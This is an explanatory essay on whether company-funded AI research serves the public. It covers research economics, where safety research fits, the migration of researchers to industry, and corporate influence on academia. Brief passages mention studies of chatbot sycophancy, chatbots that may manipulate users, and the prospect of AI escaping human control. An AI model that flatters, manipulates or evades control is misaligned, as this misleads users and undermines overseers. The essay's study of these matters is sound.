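# Does company-led AI research serve the public interest? Basic research, applied research and AI safety

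## Basic research, applied research and the public interest

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build computer systems that can write, reason, see or act, and study how those systems work and affect people. Universities once led the field, but companies now build almost all of the leading models, so company managers decide much of what researchers study, what they publish and what outsiders may inspect. Some critics say the pursuit of profit draws researchers away from work the public needs, including safety research, which aims to find or reduce harm from AI systems. Others answer that safety research has to happen inside the companies, because they have the strongest models. A third group would divide the work among companies, universities and independent organisations.

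Much of the vocabulary of this dispute comes from an older argument about who should pay for science that has no immediate use. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015), a handbook on research statistics from an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gives the standard definitions. Basic research is experimental or theoretical work aimed mainly at gaining new knowledge, "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is also original investigation, but it has a specific practical goal. A third category, experimental development, is systematic work that uses existing knowledge to make new or better products. It probably includes much of the engineering behind a commercial chatbot.

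These definitions depend on the purpose of the research. Someone who proves a theorem about neural networks out of curiosity is doing basic research, even if a company uses the theorem the following week. The OECD warns against treating the categories as a sequence, since development can inform basic research and basic research can lead straight to a product. It also recognises "oriented basic research", which has a general aim, such as saving energy, but no specific use in view. A lot of AI safety research looks like oriented basic research.

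### Why firms leave some research undone

The best-known case for spending taxes on basic research is *Science—the Endless Frontier*, a report to the US president by Vannevar Bush (1945), the engineer who had run the government's wartime research office. Bush called basic research "scientific capital", a fund from which practical applications draw. He argued that companies would turn knowledge into products because doing so was profitable. They would not build up the fund itself, because their laboratories worked under commercial pressure and towards preconceived goals, whereas universities gave scientists more freedom. By his estimate, industry and government together spent six times as much on research as universities and research institutes in 1930, and nearly ten times as much in 1940, almost all of it on applied work. He admitted that these figures rested on somewhat arbitrary definitions.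 He proposed a federal programme of about $10 million a year, rising to perhaps $50 million, and five years later Congress created the National Science Foundation.

Bush's budget also allowed for "important applied research in the public interest", and he wanted government laboratories to expand in fields of public importance that private organisations served badly. So even he did not assume that markets would provide all applied research. His model still has opponents. Atkinson (2026) urged a US Senate committee to "abandon the dominant paradigm of investigator-led basic research", in which scientists choose their own topics, because the country now faces industrial competition from China.

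Two economists who worked at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, gave a fuller account of why industry would hold back from basic research. In his 1959 paper "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", Richard Nelson began with the problem that those who pay for the research are often not those who gain from it. Basic research often proves useful far from the laboratory that did it, and often many years later. A firm with many different products has a better chance of using the results, so Nelson expected broad firms to do more basic research than narrow ones. Today's large technology companies fit his description of a broad firm fairly well.

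In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Kenneth Arrow (1962) put the argument in general form. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Nobody can predict what a project will find, so firms that dislike risk spend too little on research. Owners also struggle to keep information to themselves, because using it tends to reveal it and employees take it to other firms. Buyers can't judge information until they see it, and then they no longer need to pay for it. Once information exists, one more person can use it at almost no cost, so charging any price excludes some people who would have benefited. Patents make it easier for owners to control their information, but they also exclude more people from using it.

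Arrow gives the example of tests showing that a certain metal resists high heat. A second inventor who then examines chemically related metals has used the discovery, and so has anyone who benefits from what the second inventor finds. No workable patent law could charge all of them. The problem is worst for basic research, because its output is used only as an input to other research. Arrow concluded that government, or some other body not guided by profit and loss, would have to finance part of the research, though he had no easy way to decide how much.

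Economists call something a public good if many people can use it at once and its owner finds it hard or costly to keep out those who do not pay. Published knowledge comes close to fitting this definition. The economic chapter of the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a US study of public support for computing research, makes explicit that governments are not the only possible suppliers of such goods. Private firms can supply them too, but they supply too few.

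In a hypothetical example, a company can afford one of two research projects, each costing 10. The first is worth 30 to society, including the company, but the company gets only 6 because rivals and the public use most of the results for free. The second is worth 14 to society, and the company gets 12 of that.

| | Cost | Worth to society | Return to the firm | Firm's profit | Society's net gain |
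|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First project | 10 | 30 | 6 | −4 | 20 |
| Second project | 10 | 14 | 12 | 2 | 4 |

The company picks the second project, and would refuse the first even if it had money for both. Nobody has behaved badly, yet society ends up 16 worse off than it could have been. A grant of slightly more than 4 would make the first project profitable, but the company would prefer it to the second only if the grant exceeded 6. These results don't depend on whether either project is basic or applied.

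Firms can also spend too much on research. A company that launches a product six months before its rival may earn large profits from the head start, while customers gain only six months' use. Another may spend heavily on a slight improvement that mainly takes customers from a competitor. The National Research Council calls the first pattern racing and the second business stealing. Its study concluded that firms probably still invest too little overall, but that they crowd into some areas and ignore others of high social value. The mix of research therefore deserves as much attention as total spending.

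The theory also doesn't imply that companies will do no basic research. They do some to follow the scientific frontier, find ideas and learn what their rivals are doing. The economist Nathan Rosenberg added that a firm may have to take part in a research community to stay in touch with it, according to *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, AcaWiki's summary of his article. Companies will therefore fund some basic research, but whether they will fund enough is a separate, quantitative question.

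In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) called his original argument incomplete. He objected that market failure is a poor explanation of why universities do research, because it leaves out what universities are good at and how scientific communities work. He also gave up his assumption that basic researchers take little interest in practical uses, because of how the transistor was developed. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories, a company laboratory, built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley went back to the physics to find out why, and the resulting theory led to a Nobel Prize.

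### Where safety research falls

Shockley's work does not fit easily on a line from basic to applied research. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes replaced the line with a grid. One axis is whether a researcher seeks fundamental understanding, and the other is whether the researcher has a use in mind. The physicist Niels Bohr, who wanted to explain the atom, scores high on understanding and low on use. Thomas Edison, who wanted products that worked, scores low on understanding and high on use. Louis Pasteur scores high on both because he laid the foundations of microbiology while working on practical problems. Research in his quadrant is now called use-inspired basic research. The fourth quadrant has neither aim, and the University of Notre Dame's *Pasteurs Quadrant* gives birdwatching as an example. *Learning Sciences Research and Pasteur's Quadrant* points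 out that Stokes did not rank Pasteur's quadrant above the others or ask governments to favour it.

Nelson puts computer science as a whole in Pasteur's quadrant, next to cancer research. AI safety research is more scattered.

Training from human feedback is mostly Edison's kind of work. People compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to give more answers like the ones people preferred. The method works even though nobody knows quite why. Some researchers ask the deeper question of how people could supervise answers too difficult for them to judge, which moves their work towards Pasteur's. Testing for dangerous abilities is also Edison's kind of work. Evaluators find out whether a model could, for example, help a criminal break into a computer network, and its developer can use the results to decide whether to release it.

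Interpretability is the effort to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, and it is a very clear case of Pasteur's quadrant. Researchers want to know how a neural network represents what it has learned, many of them because they hope to catch models with harmful aims.

Learning theory is harder to place. It is the mathematical study of when a system that has learned from examples will do well on new ones, and most of it belongs in Bohr's quadrant, which covers basic research done without a practical use in mind. Safety research is by definition meant to reduce harm, so a theorist who takes up learning theory for that reason has a use in mind and belongs in Pasteur's quadrant. Read strictly, this definition leaves no safety research in Bohr's quadrant, even though theory that nobody pursued for safety's sake may one day matter a great deal to safety.

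People often confuse the distinction between basic and applied research with two others. One is between safety research and capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. The other is between work that benefits the public and work whose benefits the company keeps. The table gives a rough judgement of the typical project in each area.

| Kind of work | Place on the grid | Effect on capability or usefulness | Who gains |
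|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Edison | Large | Mostly the company and its customers |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | Edison | Usually small | The company in part; everyone, if it publishes the tests |
| Interpretability | Pasteur | Uncertain | Mixed |
| Learning theory | Bohr or Pasteur | Possible but distant | Mostly other researchers |

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) see no clear boundary between safety and capability research, which makes spending rules harder to write. They note that human feedback began as a safety technique and turned out to make chatbots more helpful. They also list three reasons for a company to pay for safety work. It protects the company's reputation, helps with regulation and can make the product more useful. Where those reasons are strong, safety research resembles the second project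 in the invented example, and the company will fund it without being prompted.

Companies can have weak incentives to do research even when it is applied. One example would be a free, shared test of whether AI agents from different companies behave dangerously when they deal with one another. This would be applied research because it has a specific practical goal. But the test would be most useful if every developer used it, and charging for it would drive users away. The National Research Council makes the same point about technical standards such as the thread sizes of nuts and bolts, which a whole industry needs but no single firm may find worth designing. Delaney and colleagues name safety among interacting AI systems as one of three areas in which they did not expect companies' incentives to grow much. A government that funded basic research and left all applied research to industry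 would miss this kind of work.

### Three tests of the public interest

Research can be basic without being good for the public, so the public interest has to be judged separately, by which questions researchers study, whether they share their results, and whether outsiders can check those results. The choice of questions matters because, in the invented example, the harm came from the choice of project. Sharing matters because others can easily reuse knowledge. Outside checks matter because people have reason to trust a result less when researchers conceal how they got it, especially if they sell the product in question.

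A company's research can serve the public interest in some ways but not others. The company may study an important danger but not publish its findings, or publish a striking result about a model that nobody else can examine. Sharing more is not always better, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard also helps attackers.

The first test is the hardest to apply, because people disagree about which harms matter most. Some worry most about disasters, such as AI escaping human control or helping someone build a weapon. Others put discrimination, surveillance, fraud or lost jobs first. Any count of safety research therefore depends on which harms it covers. Delaney and colleagues counted technical work on building systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks from misuse or accidents. That is broader than alignment, which means making an AI system act as its developers or users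 intend, but it leaves out work on reducing risks from systems already in use. This omission matters because a model can pass every laboratory test (pre-deployment research) and still affect its users in ways that only a study of the released product would reveal (deployment research). Such a count would be of little use to someone mainly concerned with how chatbots affect lonely teenagers.

### Compute, models and counting

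Whether a university can choose its own questions or check a company's answers depends a good deal on compute, the processing power used to train, run and study AI models. Compute is often counted in GPUs, the specialised chips that do most of the processing. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues wrote that the leading companies were training models that each needed tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute.

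Training produces a huge set of learned numbers, the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and, with enough compute, run it on their own machines and examine its internals. With a closed model, outsiders can normally only send requests and read the responses, which is enough for many tests of behaviour but rules out most interpretability work. A developer that releases a model's weights may still keep other things private, such as the training data.

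Comparisons between companies and universities usually count papers and citations, and the counting method can change the result. If a paper has three authors at a company and one at a university, fractional authorship gives the company three quarters of the credit and the university one quarter. Whole counting gives each a full paper, so the totals add up to more papers than exist. A third method gives all the credit to the first author's institution. Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation, so a study that a university student led with five company co-authors would count only if the company posted it.

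Citations, the references that later papers make to an earlier one, measure attention more than quality, and older papers have had longer to collect them. Paper and citation counts both miss work that companies never publish because it would help competitors, because it raises security concerns, or because nobody wanted to write it up. Some researchers therefore count models as well. Epoch AI, a research group, lists "notable" models, selected for performance, citations or historical importance, and a company that publishes very little can still appear on the list.

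## How AI research moved from universities to companies

Companies took part in AI research from the beginning. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories were two of the four organisers of the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name. But in the United States, most of the money for the first decades of research came from the government, especially the military. The Office of Naval Research paid for the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt developed at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in the late 1950s. From 1963, the Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) made large grants to AI groups at MIT, Stanford and what is now Carnegie Mellon University, and for some years let them choose most of their own topics.

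ARPA also paid for ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Chesterman and Loy, 2026) counts the early work on it at UCLA, Utah and other sites among the achievements of academic laboratories. The paper also mentions PageRank, the web page ranking method behind Google's rise, which came out of graduate work at Stanford. But public support was never steady. Britain cut its AI funding after a damning official review in 1973, and at about the same time ARPA began to insist that the research it funded be useful to the military.

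Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units that learn from examples. For decades few researchers worked on them, and most of those who did were at universities. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon, popularised backpropagation, a way of calculating how each connection should change to reduce the network's errors. The main corporate exception was Bell Labs, where Yann LeCun built networks that read handwritten digits. Banks later used these networks to process cheques. Interest then faded again, and from 2004 a small group around Hinton relied partly on support from CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation with government funding.

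In 2012, Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a contest to label photographs from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that Fei-Fei Li and other academics had assembled. They used a neural network that they had trained on two graphics chips made for video games. Its five best guesses did not include the right label for about 15% of the pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up.

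Companies reacted quickly. Google bought the three researchers' new firm in 2013, and Facebook hired LeCun at the end of that year. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up with roots in University College London. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre, which shows how much a single company could set back a university group.

Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. A transformer compares all the words in a passage with one another at once instead of reading them in order, so developers can spread its training across many chips. It relies heavily on attention, a technique that Yoshua Bengio's group at the University of Montreal introduced for translation in 2014. In 2018 OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, trained a transformer to predict the next word in thousands of books and called the result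 GPT.

That first GPT took a month to train on eight GPUs, which many university laboratories could have managed, and the books came from a collection that academics had put together. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced two years later, had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), about 1,500 times as many. The method was public, but hardly any university could afford to use it at that scale. OpenAI had trouble paying for such work too, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm, with a cap on investors' returns, to fund more spending on compute and staff.

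By 2024 the Nobel prizes reflected this change. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the chemistry prize with David Baker of the University of Washington for work on predicting and designing proteins. Chesterman and Loy imagine academics watching the ceremony and sensing that the frontier of discovery was moving away from them, "perhaps permanently". That may be too gloomy a conclusion to draw from one year's prizes, especially since the physics prize went to Hinton and John Hopfield for work on neural networks from the 1980s, most of it done at universities.

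### Compute, data and people

Modern AI research needs compute, data and skilled people, and companies came to have far more of all three.

The gap between universities and companies is easiest to see in compute. In 2021, the average image-classification model built by a company had 29 times as many parameters as the average one built by a university. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to compute, but other figures also show the gap. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. In Canada, academics' demand for GPUs on the national research computing platform grew 25-fold in the decade after 2013, and by the end of that period the platform could meet only a fifth of it.

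According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field from a Stanford University institute, the cost of GPU computation has fallen by more than 99% since 2006. Companies increased the amount they used faster than the price fell. At the end of 2025, the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to about 17 million H100s, a powerful Nvidia GPU that analysts use as a unit of measurement. That capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, far faster than any university budget grows.

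Smaller organisations can partly make up the difference by choosing their training data carefully. Stanford HAI gives the example of Olmo 3.1 Think, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, which it describes as comparable on several tests to Grok 4, from the company xAI. Olmo 3.1 Think has about 32 billion parameters, and Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many. On one of the tests, a 2025 mathematics contest for high-school students, an Olmo 3 model scored 78% and Grok 4 scored 93%. The Olmo score is impressive for a model of that size, but calling the two comparable is generous given the 15-point gap.

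Companies collect data as a by-product of running their services. In 2020 people were sending about 100 billion WhatsApp messages a day, and no university has a comparable source. This advantage in data was smaller at first for language models, because developers trained them largely on text from the public web, which academics could download too. It has probably grown since. Companies now train leading models on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and they have begun to pay for material they can't get from the public web. In May 2025, for example, the *New York Times* agreed to license its content to Amazon for AI training.

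AI researchers moved to companies for money and computing power. In 2004, 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities took jobs in industry, and by 2020 almost 70% did. Companies also hired away professors who specialised in AI. The number hired each year rose about eightfold after 2006, much faster than the total number of computer science research faculty. A university probably loses more when a professor leaves than when a graduate does, since the professor would also have trained the next group of students.

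Academics disagree about how much harm this does, as professors at four US universities showed in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025). Some feared a brain drain that would empty the departments where future researchers train, and saw no public benefit in the departing researchers' later work. Others thought universities were benefiting from a booming labour market. The claim of no public benefit goes too far, because Google published the transformer for anyone to use, and academics everywhere rely on PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software for building neural networks from Facebook and Google. The worry about training is harder to rebut, and it depends on whether enough good researchers stay at universities.

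### Are new PhDs returning to universities?

Recent figures suggest that more of them are staying. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, surveys those departments each year on where their new PhDs have gone. The table uses the counts for AI specialists that Stanford HAI took from that survey, with percentages based on the total for the three sectors shown.

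| Year | Industry | Academia | Government | Industry's share | Academia's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 49% | 47% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 77% | 22% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 72% | 27% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 65% | 33% |

Industry's share peaked in 2022 and by 2024 had fallen back to its 2017 level. The number of graduates going to industry stayed nearly flat, at 280 and then 288, while industry's share fell by 12 percentage points. Academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, which nearly doubled its number but raised its share only by about half. Stanford HAI incorrectly says in its list of highlights that the share going to industry "has stayed flat" and that academia took all of the growth.

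Companies hired at least as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022. Universities produced more of them and kept most of the increase. Stanford HAI thinks this challenges the idea of a brain drain, and it does count against the strongest version, in which the flow out of universities only ever grows. But about two in three new AI PhDs still went to industry, and the survey's figures on new graduates don't measure how many established professors left.

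The numbers are also small enough for changes in who answers the survey to matter. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* reports that 61% of departments and schools responded in 2022 and 50% in 2024. The association warns that larger and more research-intensive departments may respond more consistently. Some of the 66 extra academic jobs could therefore reflect a change in which departments responded rather than in what graduates did.

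The Computing Research Association dealt with this problem in its latest survey by following the same departments over time. Among 63 departments that reported every year, industry's share of new PhDs with known jobs was 60.4% in 2020 and 61.4% in 2025. Comparing only these two years could hide a rise and fall in between. The figures show no sign of a turn towards academia across computing as a whole, but they don't separate out AI specialists, who may have moved in that direction.

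An academic job can also be a temporary research post, and permanent posts have not been growing. In the departments that the Computing Research Association followed, the number of assistant professors fell by 6.6% in 2025 and full professors by 5.4%. Nine in ten of the departments that answered had lost at least one faculty member. Departments still expected to have about 11.5% more assistant professors the following year. The supply of researchers may soon shrink too. The association reports that computer science doctorates rose by 16.1% in 2025 but new doctoral enrolments fell by 15%, and it expects the lower intake to reduce the number of graduates in the early 2030s.

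### Public and company spending

In 2021, US government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, and the European Commission planned to spend €1 billion (about $1.2 billion). Companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion, over 100 times the two public sums combined. This comparison exaggerates the gap in research spending because the company figure covers AI spending in general and the public sums leave out the US military and every national government in Europe and Asia.

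Spending on a single laboratory gives a narrower comparison that is more informative about research. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind, about as much as all those US agencies together gave to AI in 2021.

The balance between private and public funding varies by place and field. One estimate for the European Union attributed 67% of AI investment to the private sector and 33% to the public sector. In pharmaceutical research, companies have provided about half of the funding in recent decades, and governments and non-profits the other half. It is therefore normal for companies to play a large role in a science with commercial uses, but AI relies unusually heavily on their money.

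Public spending on AI can also strengthen companies' lead over universities, because some of it goes to companies. State-backed investment funds in China put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to Stanford HAI.

Company spending has grown enormously since 2021, mostly on data centres and their chips. Stanford HAI puts Google's capital spending at more than $150 billion in 2025. That looks too high, since Alphabet told investors in October 2025 to expect between $91 billion and $93 billion. Even Alphabet's forecast is about 60 times what US agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021. But this capital spending supports commercial services as well as research. Companies may use the same data centre to train an experimental model one week and answer customers' questions the next, and they rarely say how they divide the capacity. The comparison therefore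 shows that companies have far more resources, but not how much they spend on research.

### Who builds the models and who writes the papers

The shift to companies is clearest in Epoch AI's list of notable models. Stanford HAI counted 95 for 2025, of which 87 came from industry, 5 from collaborations between industry and universities, 2 from other organisations and 1 from a university working without a company. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. Universities used to appear more often. Stanford and Tsinghua University in Beijing each have 26 models on the list since 2014, compared with Google's 191.

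Companies also came to lead more often on performance. Across 20 standard tests of AI systems, in areas such as image recognition and translation, companies held the best result, either alone or with university partners, 62% of the time before 2017 and 91% of the time from 2020. In sentiment analysis, which means judging the emotional tone of a text, universities led 77% of the time up to 2017, but from 2020 they never led without a company.

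Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. The criteria favour organisations that can afford large systems, because record performance usually takes a lot of compute. A university group that worked out why a training method fails, or designed a better test for dangerous abilities, would have produced no model to list. The 2025 count comes from a February 2026 snapshot, and Epoch AI keeps adding older models as it finds them, but a few late additions would not change the ratio of 87 to 1 much.

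Counts of papers show almost the opposite pattern. Of roughly 258,000 AI publications in 2024, Stanford HAI excluded those whose authors' employers it could not identify. Academia produced 68.1% of the rest, government institutions 12.4% and industry 11.5%. In the United States, industry's share was about a quarter. The data cover only English-language publications and count a minor paper the same as the one that introduced the transformer.

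Companies look more important at leading AI conferences, where the share of papers with at least one company author rose from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. This is consistent with the 11.5% figure because these conferences are more selective than the literature as a whole, and the 38% includes papers with even one company author.

The most-cited AI research has recently shifted towards universities. Industry produced 19 of the top 100 AI papers from 2022 but only 6 from 2024, while academia produced the largest group in each year. Papers that companies wrote with universities are counted separately, so the drop does not show that companies' scientific influence has collapsed or that they have stopped publishing their best work. Google alone contributed to seven of the top 100 papers from 2024, as many as Stanford University and one more than the total credited to industry. The 2024 ranking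 may still change as papers gain citations.

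## The case that companies steer research away from public needs

Critics of company-led research argue that company money, computing power and jobs change which questions researchers ask, even when every study is sound and everyone means well. They describe four ways this happens. Companies choose topics close to their products. They support academics with grants, cheap computing and joint posts. Their benchmarks and highly cited papers influence what other people study. They also hire researchers who might otherwise have worked on something else.

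*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Meredith Whittaker, 2021) makes one of the broadest versions of this argument. Whittaker, a former Google employee who now runs the messaging service Signal, credited the AI successes of the 2010s mainly to the data and computing power that a few companies had built up, rather than to fundamental scientific breakthroughs. She argued that researchers who want to study modern AI therefore depend on those companies, which gives the companies influence over universities. She compared this with the Cold War, when US military funding shaped what American academics studied and dissenters suffered for it. She feared that the public and policymakers would not get the research they need on how AI harms them.

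Whittaker gives the science too little credit, since attention and the transformer were real advances. But hardly any university could afford to use the transformer at the scale of GPT-3, which supports her point about dependence. The freedom that ARPA at first gave its AI groups is a more hopeful example from the Cold War.

### Topics close to products

A company that sells a chatbot earns more if its researchers make the chatbot cheaper or more accurate, but it earns little from finding out how chatbots change the way children learn to write. This is the ordinary market failure that Nelson and Arrow described. But answering some questions could lose the company money, even if the research itself were free.

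Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that the companies with the best data on harm have the least reason to study it in public. AI companies keep detailed records of how people use their products, and researchers who study those records may find bias, leaks of private information or signs that a chatbot manipulates people. Such findings could help people who sue the company, give regulators a reason to act and put off customers. They mention lawsuits against Character.AI, whose chatbots allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, and nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers. If they are right, a grant that covers the cost of the research would not be enough to persuade a company to do it in public.

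This reasoning better explains why companies would avoid publishing research than why they would avoid doing it. A company that sells a faulty product may pay heavily for not having checked it, so it has good reason to investigate in private. Companies also publish some awkward findings. Strauss and colleagues cite Anthropic's work on sycophancy, a chatbot's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Universities have much less to fear from lawsuits over faulty products, yet only 6% of their papers in the same study dealt with high-risk uses and harms, compared with 4% of company papers, though universities lack the companies' data.

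A dispute at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, suggests that lawyers may sometimes discourage even internal research. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) reports that four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. The employees said that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's privacy.

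Commercial interest can also affect which topics get studied, even when companies have no harm to hide. Varma (2026), in *Corporate Influence as the Modern 'Thought Police' of AI Research*, gives an example from biology, where companies spend large sums on using AI to discover drugs. Varma thinks research on how proteins behave in natural environments gets far less money, but gives no figures to support this.

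### Grants, computing time and joint posts

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, argued that technology companies act as unofficial funding agencies. They said that academics who need grants propose projects the companies might like, so some questions go unstudied even though no one forbids them. To find out how many academics might feel this pressure, they checked public information on computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. The table shows how many had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 large technology companies.

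| Professors | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% |
| With a paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% |

When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and funding for graduate study, they found that 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial link to the companies.

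These percentages are uncertain because many cases are unknown. In the first row, the share of all professors with company funding could be anywhere from 29%, if none of the 118 unknown professors had it, to 73%, if all of them did. The count also covers whole careers, so one small award from years ago counts the same as a laboratory's main source of income. And the companies funded ethics researchers at the same rate as AI researchers in general, which looks more like broad support for AI than an effort to win over its critics, though an ethics researcher who relied on the money might still feel pressure from it.

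Company grants fund a fairly small part of AI research. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used the acknowledgements in papers from ten leading AI conferences to identify their funders. Companies funded 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, and public or non-profit bodies funded 51%.

Even a small share of research funding can matter if companies choose carefully whom to support. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and their co-authors describe a process called industrial selection, in which a company funds academics whose topics and methods already suit it, without interfering in their work. The money helps these academics publish more and win promotion, and some become editors and reviewers who judge others' work. The process doesn't require anyone to change their mind. In heart research, drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended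 to make drugs for irregular heartbeats look safe and effective. A large trial later found that some of these drugs raised the death rate.

For AI researchers, computing time can be as valuable as cash. In posts on social media, Whittaker said academics can either pay full price for it, which none of them can afford for the largest projects, or get it cheaply by tying themselves to a big technology company, often through a joint appointment. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which rent out computing power, profit as AI needs more of it. They stand to gain from research that makes very large models more useful, and less clearly from research on how to do without them.

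Joint posts and industry funding can overlap, as they do at the Vector Institute in Toronto. The institute gets about a third of its money from industry, and its faculty has included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla complained that it had said little about ethical problems caused by its funders, although they accepted that the funding might not be the reason.

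Company influence also reaches academic conferences on the harms of technology. The leading one, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), had sponsors in 2021 that included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI, along with several charitable foundations. In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) found that at least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology firms, while few organisers came from civil rights or activist groups. They argued that the conference treats political disputes as technical problems and leaves little room for people harmed by automated systems. They also argued that it gives company-funded studies the same authority as critical ones by publishing them together.

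Their main example is an audit of Pymetrics, a company whose software scores job applicants. Pymetrics paid university researchers to check the software and agreed with them on what to examine. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive. The team tested the software against a US hiring guideline, under which applicants of every sex, race and ethnic group should pass at least four fifths as often as those in the most successful group. If 50% of men pass, at least 40% of women should. The software met this standard, and Pymetrics advertised it as "independently audited".

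The researchers disclosed the funding and the limits on their work, and the arrangement gave them access to source code that outsiders normally can't see. Young and colleagues accepted that a different arrangement might have produced the same result. But they objected that the legal threshold defines fairness narrowly, and doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the software had failed. The second objection is more serious, because readers can't learn about audits that companies paid for and then kept secret.

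### Benchmarks and citations

Researchers compare AI systems using shared tests called benchmarks. Someone with a new method usually has to show that it beats existing ones on a well-known benchmark, so whoever designs the benchmark has some control over what counts as progress. OpenAI created widely used tests of programming and school mathematics, and paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Companies can therefore influence the work of academics they have never funded.

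But academics also influence companies through benchmarks. Academics created ImageNet, as well as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and SWE-bench, which asks AI systems to fix faults in real software. Companies spent years competing for high scores on all three. Benchmarks are probably the weakest of the four routes of company influence, because a university can design a good test without the money to train a large model.

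The evidence on citations is stronger. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of company-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with public or non-profit funding and 2% of papers with no declared funder. Company-funded papers also tended to favor recent work and other company-funded papers in their citations, though the bias toward other company-funded papers was only about 2%.

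High citation rates don't prove that company money changed the direction of the field. Companies may fund researchers who were already doing popular work, and a paper that comes with a powerful free model will attract citations because people use the model. Acknowledgements can also miss company involvement. Employees seldom thank their own employer for a grant, so some papers written inside companies are probably counted as having no funder.

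### Hiring

Hiring a researcher affects all of their work, while a grant may affect only one project. Schneier on Security's *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reports an estimate from a model that drew on nearly seven million papers. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry in the next year than those ten years in with average citations. The estimate compares two extreme groups and leaves out how many people in either group moved. Still, it suggests that companies recruit many of the academics who would have gone on to lead research groups. Schneier and Sanders worry that universities will lose independent critics and curiosity-driven research.

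A researcher who moves to a company may also lose the freedom to criticise it. In 2020 managers at Google asked Timnit Gebru, who helped lead its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google employees from it. She objected and soon left the company. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. The paper appeared at the FAccT conference the following year and became one of the best-known criticisms of language models, but the dispute may have made other employees more cautious about what they wrote.

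Companies can, however, save money on hiring good scientists by giving them some freedom. Schneier and Sanders cite studies in which researchers accepted about 20% less pay for industry jobs that allowed them to publish than for similar jobs that did not.

### Do company ties go with different topics?

Comparing the topics of researchers with and without company ties is a more direct approach than counting grants and job moves, which can't show what researchers would have studied otherwise. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 295 papers in leading journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, received money from or collaborated with Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 20% of the papers revealed such a tie anywhere in their text.

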